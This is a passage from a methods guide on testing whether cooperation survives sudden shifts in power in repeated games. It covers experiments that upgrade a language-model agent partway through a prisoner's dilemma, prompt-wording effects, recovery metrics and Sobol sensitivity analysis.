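A random ending prevents the agents from planning around a last round, but the chance of ending after each round has to be small. If δ were 0.7 and reflected only the chance of another round, about one game in 1,250 would reach round 21. With a 1% chance of ending after each round (δ = 0.99), 82% of games reach round 21 and 45% reach round 80. The researcher can draw each game's length in advance and run only the games that reach round 80. This doesn't favour any condition, because the length doesn't depend on what the agents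 do. At this δ, player 2 would have to give player 1 between about 1 and 2 points per round to keep it cooperating.

The first 20 rounds are the baseline phase. The researcher continues only those runs in which both agents cooperated in at least nine of the last ten rounds, and reports how many runs failed this test. A language-model agent's memory of the game is text, so the researcher can save a run after round 20 and continue it from the same point under every condition:

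| What changes from round 21 | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How cooperation would have developed anyway |
| A new copy of the same model replaces player 1 | The effect of replacement itself |
| A more capable model replaces player 1 | The effect of greater skill at the same game |
| Player 1's payoff for mutual defection rises to 4 at once | The effect of new power |
| The same payoff rises to 4 over 20 rounds | The effect of speed |
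| A more capable model replaces player 1 and the payoff rises to 4 | Whether skill and power reinforce each other |

The new copy and the more capable model both receive player 1's instructions and the full record of the game. Without that record, the upgrade would also erase the shared history, as in GovSim, where the newcomer didn't know about the group's agreement. Turning on step-by-step reasoning for player 1 is a better test than switching to another company's model because it changes fewer other things, though the effect may be small, judging by the results for Gemini 3 Flash.

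On the ramp, player 1's payoff for mutual defection rises by 0.15 per round. Without side payments, the equilibrium test predicts that cooperation fails from round 34, when that payoff reaches 3.1. If cooperation ends in round 21 under the step but survives past round 34 on the ramp, the agents are probably using the extra time to find new terms. To compare the step and the ramp at equal power, the researcher should measure both from round 41. A change of model can't be ramped exactly, but the researcher can move through intermediate models or raise the limit on reasoning in stages.

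Player 2's payoffs never change, so it learns of the upgrade only if someone tells it or player 1's behaviour reveals it. The researcher can leave player 2 uninformed, tell it about the upgrade when it happens in round 21, or warn it in round 11. The version with the warning has to branch off after round 10, because the warning could change play in rounds 11 to 20.

A false announcement can help identify why cooperation breaks down. Player 2 hears that player 1 is now a more capable model, but the replacement is only a new copy of the old one. If cooperation falls as far as it does after a real, announced upgrade, player 2's fear is enough to explain the fall. If it falls only after real upgrades, including unannounced ones, player 1 is probably exploiting its advantage. Announcing the new copy truthfully is also a useful comparison, because any announcement can prompt players to start afresh,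 as the new instructions may have done in the experiment by Vespa and colleagues.

The same design works for a shared pool. Four equal agents could manage the SovSim pool for 20 rounds before one gains the right to take last and without limit. The two games complement each other because the new power makes the old terms impossible in the prisoner's dilemma, while in the pool game the agent that gains it has good reason to hold back, even if it is selfish. If cooperation fails in both games, that suggests the agents handle new power badly, whatever the incentives.

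### Measuring recovery

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues calculate a resilience score that a researcher could adapt. It compares each measure of the group's welfare with its level in undisturbed runs, both while welfare declines and while it recovers. A score of 1 means that the disturbance did no harm, even temporarily. For the score to work this way, a researcher would need to use the average ratio in each period. The formula as printed adds up the ratios over time and then multiplies by time again, so an unharmed group would score more than 1 in a long game.

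Different patterns of cooperation can produce the same average score. For example, if cooperation falls to half the control level for ten rounds and then stays at 90% of that level for 30 rounds, the average is 80%, the same as if it had stayed at 80% throughout. The researcher should therefore also report the lowest level, the final level and the time to recovery. Recovery could be defined as the first round from which cooperation stays within five percentage points of the control level for ten rounds, averaged over runs.

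The researcher needs to measure the division of payoffs separately from the cooperation rate. If player 2 pays 1.5 per round to keep player 1 cooperating, the cooperation rate stays at 100% while player 2's income falls from 3 to 1.5. The researcher can also force player 2 to defect once, late in the game, to see whether player 1 still punishes defection. Removing the upgrade after round 80 in some runs would test for hysteresis, meaning whether the upgrade's effects on play persist after it is gone.

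The number of runs needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the survival rate from 90% to 70%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 62 runs per condition. A fall from 80% to 40% requires about 23, and a fall from 53% to 33%, as in GovSim, would require about 95. Continuing the same saved runs under every condition can reduce these numbers, because the conditions then share the same past. Each run counts as one observation, because the 60 rounds after an upgrade are not independent of each other.

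### What can distort the result

The wording of the prompt can affect cooperation more than anything in the game. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with 30 runs per condition, in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*. They gave the agents the same strategic personality in different formats. When they replaced a plain version with a descriptive one, cooperation between two GPT-5.2 agents fell from 98.2% to 23.0%.

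| Model | Largest change in cooperation from the personality's format | Largest change from the description of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78 points | 3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 75 points | 19 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36 points | 9 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 points | 9 points |

Testing the prompt on one agent at a time would miss much of the format's effect. The same change in format moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by only 27 points on average against four fixed strategies, but by 75 points when it played a copy of itself and the two agents could react to each other. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also became more sensitive to the format when they played copies of themselves, but DeepSeek-V3.2 became less so.

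All the conditions in the upgrade test continue from the same saved run, so they share a prompt, and a bias that affects them equally cancels out. The prompt's wording could still change how agents respond to the upgrade. The researcher should therefore repeat the whole comparison with several wordings, for example eight with eight runs each, and check that the effect has the same sign in most of them. Ye and colleagues offer an audit card for recording which such choices a study has varied. The researcher should also repeat the comparison with different models, since changing the model was enough to turn the development race described earlier from mostly safe to mostly unsafe.

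Agents may also recognise the game from their training data. The models in *CoopEval* did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and the paper suggests this could be because the game is simple or appears often in training data. A model might therefore keep cooperating after an upgrade only because it is repeating the textbook answer. To reduce this risk, the researcher can describe the game as a business problem, avoid the words "cooperate" and "defect", and use unfamiliar payoffs. For example, multiplying the payoffs by 7 and adding 4 gives 39, 25, 11 and 4, which leaves the critical discount factor at 0.5. The run with no upgrade needs the same payoffs, because some models behave differently when the scale of payoffs changes.

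A known last round creates another false signal. SovSim's prompts include the number of rounds remaining, and in runs where the pool lasted, the GPT-4o and o3 kings took little until the last round, then took a large share. The large share was the selfish choice, because in the final round taking all 75 earns 25 and taking 15 earns 20. If an agent had gained a king's powers in round 11 of 12, the same behaviour would have looked like an immediate response to the upgrade. The random ending avoids this, as long as neither the prompt nor the agents' notes reveal the length of the game.

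A more capable replacement may also have been trained differently to be helpful or honest. If cooperation rises after the upgrade, the cause could be better reasoning or a friendlier character. One check is to reverse the replacement, starting with the more capable model and switching to the weaker one in round 21. Another is to use several pairs of older and newer models from different companies. If cooperation rises with capability in most pairs, differences in character are a less likely explanation.

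## Finding which parameters decide the result

Each of these test results applies only to the parameter values used. If cooperation fails at a δ of 0.7, the modeller still doesn't know whether it would have survived with slightly more patience, a smaller jump or a later one. When only two or three parameters are in doubt, the simplest way to find out is to map the outcomes across their possible values.

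### A map of the running example

Suppose that before each new round there is a probability q that player 1's T rises permanently from 5 to 9. Both players know q, use grim trigger and cannot pay each other. Every combination of δ and q then leads to one of three outcomes:

| Best outcome the players can sustain | Condition |
|---|---|
| Cooperation continues after the jump | δ ≥ 0.75 |
| Cooperation ends at the jump | δ < 0.75 and δ(1 − q) ≥ 0.5 |
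| Cooperation never starts | δ < 0.75 and δ(1 − q) < 0.5 |

The value 0.75 is the critical discount factor after the jump, and the condition on q was derived earlier for a jump that leaves only defection. At δ = 0.7, the players can cooperate until the jump if q is at most 0.29, which means the jump takes at least three and a half rounds to arrive on average.

The outcome changes abruptly at a δ of 0.75. If q is 0.5, players with a δ of 0.74 never cooperate, while players with a δ of 0.76 can cooperate for ever. The value of q determines whether cooperation starts only when δ is below 0.75, because above that the jump doesn't end cooperation.

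The next table gives the results for other jump sizes. The last three columns show each outcome's share of the map when δ ranges from 0.5 to 1 and q from 0 to 1.

| New value of T | Lowest δ for cooperation after the jump | Continues | Ends at the jump | Never starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.60 | 80% | 2% | 18% |
| 9 | 0.75 | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| 13 | 0.83 | 33% | 16% | 51% |
| 21 | 0.90 | 20% | 21% | 59% |

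Although the condition δ(1 − q) ≥ 0.5 doesn't include the jump's size, a larger jump prevents cooperation from starting in more cases because it raises the δ above which q has no effect.

Responding faster can move the players to a part of the map where cooperation is possible. If they decide once a year, with a δ of 0.7 and a q of 0.5, cooperation never starts. Deciding every six months instead would raise δ to 0.84 per round, and cooperation could continue even after the jump.

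### Parameters that can help or harm

More patience never reduces cooperation on this map, but it makes war more likely in Powell's model of a rising and a declining state. If the rising state's chance of winning starts at 0.3 and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 per round, the smallest one-round increase in that chance that makes war certain falls from about 0.37 at δ = 0.7 to 0.22 at δ = 0.95.

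Patience gives players less reason to cheat in the prisoner's dilemma, because a cheater gives up future cooperation. The declining state expects to lose ground and can prevent this only by fighting now, so it has more reason to fight if it is patient.

Both effects can apply to the same two parties. Suppose two states have a trade agreement with the payoffs of the running example, and also divide a territory in which one state's chance of winning a war is about to rise from 0.3 to 0.6. If they treat the two matters separately, the trade agreement lasts only if δ is at least 0.5, but war is certain if δ exceeds 0.8. They can therefore keep both trade and peace only if δ is between 0.5 and 0.8.

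Whether patience has any effect can also depend on another parameter. In the race between two firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the discount rate doesn't affect whether pacing is an equilibrium if the hazard is constant and each firm sees the other's progress at once. The discount rate does matter when development is hidden. In the earlier example with a hazard of 0.9, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 raises the longest detection lag at which pacing remains an equilibrium from 0.61 to 0.98, according to Fudenberg and Koh's formula.

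Faster detection usually helps cooperation, but in *Racing to Ruin* it can also reward a firm for waiting until its rival has stopped. This can destroy cooperation only when firms strongly distrust each other. With the parameters used earlier, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that each firm must put the chance that its rival is rational between about 7% and 12%. At higher levels of trust, the detection speed that makes firms willing to stop first is lower than the speed at which the temptation to wait rules out stopping together.

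Shared risk helps cooperation if restraint reduces the risk, but otherwise makes cooperation harder. Suppose a disaster could end the running example after any round. If the chance is 31% whatever the players do, the effect is the same as making them less patient. A δ of 0.6 effectively falls to 0.41, which is too low to sustain cooperation. If the same danger arises only in rounds when someone defects, a δ of 0.45 is enough, because a defector also risks losing all future payoffs.

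In *Racing to Ruin*, too, the danger comes only from continued development, so a higher hazard makes restraint easier. In the earlier example, racing for ever is an equilibrium when the average detection delay is above 15 units of time. Doubling the hazard raises that threshold to 35.

### What each parameter does

The table shows the usual effect of each parameter and the model behind it. "Harms" means that an increase makes cooperation harder to sustain.

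| Parameter | Effect of an increase | Model | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the shift relative to the bargaining surplus | Harms | Powell's bargaining model | The rising side cannot promise enough to make waiting worthwhile |
| Speed of the jump relative to response time | Harms | Bargaining and adaptive populations | The parties have less time to make concessions or recover |
| Payoff that moves | T or P harms, R helps | Repeated prisoner's dilemma | T raises the gain from cheating, P softens the punishment and R makes cooperation more valuable |
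| Strong player's outside option | Harms | Repeated prisoner's dilemma | The strong player loses less when the agreement ends |
| Predictability of the date | Harms if only defection can follow | Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Players have nothing to protect in the last round before the jump |
| Detection lag | Usually harms | Repeated prisoner's dilemma and races | A cheater gains for longer before the others respond |
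| Ability to compensate | Helps | Games with payments and bargaining | The side that gains from the agreement can pay the other to keep it |
| Number of players | Either | Several | More players can share a payment, but more of them can also break the agreement |

Whether the rising state can compensate the declining state depends partly on how soon it can do so. In the earlier version of Powell's model where the chance of winning jumps from 0.3 to 0.7 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, war is worth a total of 12 to the declining state, but the rising state can hand over or credibly promise only 8.6.

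A loan that let the rising state pay another 3.4 immediately would close the gap. The rising state would still keep 8, compared with 4 from a war. A modeller who assumes that each round's payments must come out of that round's income should therefore say so.

More players also mean more possible sources of a jump. Suppose each of n players has an independent chance q of a jump before the next round, and a single jump ends cooperation. With the same critical discount factor, the condition becomes δ(1 − q)ⁿ ≥ 0.5. At δ = 0.7, the highest q that meets this condition is 0.29 if only one player can jump, 0.15 if two can, and 0.03 if ten can.

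But more players don't always make restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh note that the reasoning that limits a two-firm race applies to any number of firms when each firm immediately sees the others stop.

### Changing one parameter at a time

Most simulations have too many parameters to map and no formula for the boundaries. Sensitivity analysis measures how much each uncertain input contributes to uncertainty in the result. The simplest version varies one input across its range and holds the others at their starting values. As *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) points out, plotting the results can reveal thresholds and show whether the response is a straight line or a curve.

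This method can miss changes that work only in combination. At δ = 0.55 and q = 0.4 in the map above, cooperation never starts. Neither raising δ to 0.7 nor lowering q to 0.1 changes this on its own, but doing both makes cooperation possible. A modeller who tried only the separate changes would wrongly conclude that neither parameter mattered.

The problem grows with the number of parameters. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) calculate that changing ten parameters one at a time leaves more than 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored. For the eight parameters in the table, the same calculation gives about 98%. They reviewed 280 highly cited papers from many fields and found that about a third relied on changing one parameter at a time. This method is adequate only if the model is linear, and a model in which cooperation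 suddenly collapses isn't.

These plots are still a useful first step, because they take little compute and show where to look more closely. But the modeller should repeat them from several starting points, including some close to a suspected threshold.

### Measuring interactions

A Sobol analysis varies all the parameters at once and divides the variance of the result among them. A parameter's first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the modeller knew the parameter's exact value. The total-effect index also includes the parameter's interactions with others, where the effect of one parameter depends on the value of another.

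The modeller chooses a range for each parameter and draws two sets of N random combinations of parameter values. For each parameter, the modeller then copies the first set but takes that parameter's values from the second. Comparing the model's results across these sets shows how much the parameter matters while everything else varies. With d parameters this takes N(d + 2) runs, with N in the hundreds or thousands, according to *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025). The SALib package, which *SSRCA* (2025) used, draws the samples and calculates how much each parameter matters.

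The running example is simple enough to calculate exactly. The result is 1 if the players can cooperate at the start and 0 if they can't. T rises to 9 at the jump, and q can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

| Range of δ | δ alone | δ with interactions | q alone | q with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 70% | 90% | 10% | 30% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 5% | 35% | 65% | 95% |

Which parameter matters most depends on the range of values the modeller considers. If δ can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, the most important factor is whether it is above 0.75. If δ is at most 0.7, cooperation always ends at the jump, so the timing of the jump matters most. A claim that patience matters more than timing therefore means little unless the modeller states the ranges and explains where they came from.

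Which parameters matter also depends on the result being measured. If the modeller records whether cooperation continues after the jump, q has no effect, and δ accounts for all the variation over the wider range. For a simulation that tracks cooperation over time, *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* suggests analysing a single number, such as the average or the minimum.

Interactions are strongest near thresholds because one parameter often determines whether another has any effect. In the first row of the table, interactions account for 20% of the variance, twice as much as q alone. But Sobol indices don't show the direction of an effect. In the example with trade and territory, patience would have a high index, but the index wouldn't show that patience helps up to 0.8 and harms beyond that.

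### Keeping the number of runs manageable

With eight parameters and N = 1,000, a Sobol analysis needs 10,000 runs. If each run is an 80-round game between two language-model agents, that is 1.6 million decisions. The modeller can start with Morris screening, which changes parameters one at a time from many different starting points and would need 180 runs for twenty starting points. The modeller can then fix the parameters that have little effect from any starting point.

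Another way to reduce the number of runs is to concentrate them near the boundary. *From Model-Based Screening to Data-Driven Surrogates* (2026) does this with a simulated ecosystem. A first batch of 3,250 runs showed that the system shifted towards extinction once hunting zones covered more than about 31% of the area. A second, more focused batch of 13,000 runs showed that interactions between parameters accounted for most of the variation. The study also trained a statistical model on the results that needs less compute than the simulation. This model's predictions were least certain near the tipping points, so a modeller could use that uncertainty to decide where to run more simulations.

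Runs with identical settings can also differ by chance, especially near a threshold. If cooperation survives in half of runs, the standard error over 20 runs is 11 percentage points, compared with 5 if it survives in 95% of them. The modeller should repeat runs at the same settings to avoid mistaking random variation for the effect of a parameter.

Some parameters exist only under certain rules. For example, payment size is meaningless if players can't pay each other, and so is detection lag if everyone sees the jump. *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model* (2026) argues that standard variance-based methods are inadequate when options depend on each other in this way. A simple solution is to analyse each set of rules separately and compare the results.

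A model's behavioural rules can matter more than its numerical parameters. In *Sensitivity analysis of agent-based models*, Borgonovo, Pangallo and colleagues (2022) tested a classic simulation of how organisations make decisions and found that a non-numerical element influenced the results most. They recommend varying rules and parameters together.

In the running example, the modeller has to decide who gains from the jump and whether players can pay each other. If the jump raises both players' T to 9 and payments aren't allowed, the critical discount factor is 0.75. Allowing payments doesn't lower it, because below 0.75 any payment that kept one player cooperating would make the other defect. Without payments, it also stays at 0.75 if only one player gains. If only one player gains and payments are allowed, it falls to 0.67, because the player who didn't gain can pay the other to keep cooperating.

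Allowing a different agreement after the jump, such as the turn-taking described earlier, can change the result even more. At δ = 0.6 on the original map, it removes the limit on q.

### Reporting which equilibrium the players reach

The conditions on the map show only that cooperation is possible. Permanent defection is an equilibrium everywhere on it, including where δ is above 0.75. A modeller therefore needs to say whether cooperation occurs in none, some or all of the equilibria. In the race between firms, for example, a modeller can't predict from the hazard alone what happens in the range where both racing and pacing are equilibria.

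The answer also depends on which strategies the model allows. Fudenberg and Koh show that if firms in that range can also respond to past behaviour and are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which they take turns at risky development and both earn more than by pacing. A modeller who assumes that players choose the most profitable equilibrium could therefore predict a more dangerous one.

One way to report the uncertainty is to redraw the map with a stricter test. Under risk dominance, which accounts for the fear of being exploited, the δ needed after the jump rises from 0.75 to 0.78. At δ = 0.7, cooperation starts only if q is at most 0.14, down from 0.29. Cooperation depends most on trust in the parameter combinations that pass only the weaker test.

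For a simulation, the modeller should report the starting mix of strategies and the share of runs that reached each outcome. An average cooperation rate of 50% could mean that everyone cooperated half the time, or that half the groups cooperated fully and the rest not at all.

### A checklist for someone else's model

- Which payoff, probability or delay does the jump change, and for whom? Check that it isn't just a change of units.
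- What do the players believe about the date of the jump, including the last possible one?
- What can the side that is about to fall behind do before the jump? A model without a preventive attack can't show that a shift in power is safe.
- Can the players agree on new terms, pay each other, take turns or limit the jump? If they can choose only between the old agreement and permanent defection, the model may exaggerate the danger.
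- How much real time does a round represent? Change its length and adjust δ, q and the response time to match. The result should change only if the players really do respond faster or slower.
- Is there a run with no jump, and one with a gradual change of the same total size?
- Did the modeller change parameters together, and choose their ranges before seeing the results? Saltelli and colleagues warn that modellers may narrow the ranges to avoid an inconveniently wide spread of outcomes.
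- How close is the main example to a boundary? At a δ of 0.76, a confident prediction that cooperation survives a rise in T to 9 could fail because of a small error in measuring patience.
- Does more patience, faster detection or greater shared risk help or harm in this model, and why? If the explanation depends on what the future holds or who causes the risk, check that the real situation matches.
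- Which equilibrium does the conclusion describe, and why would the players reach it? Look for evidence from the kind of player in question, whether people, firms, states or a particular AI model.
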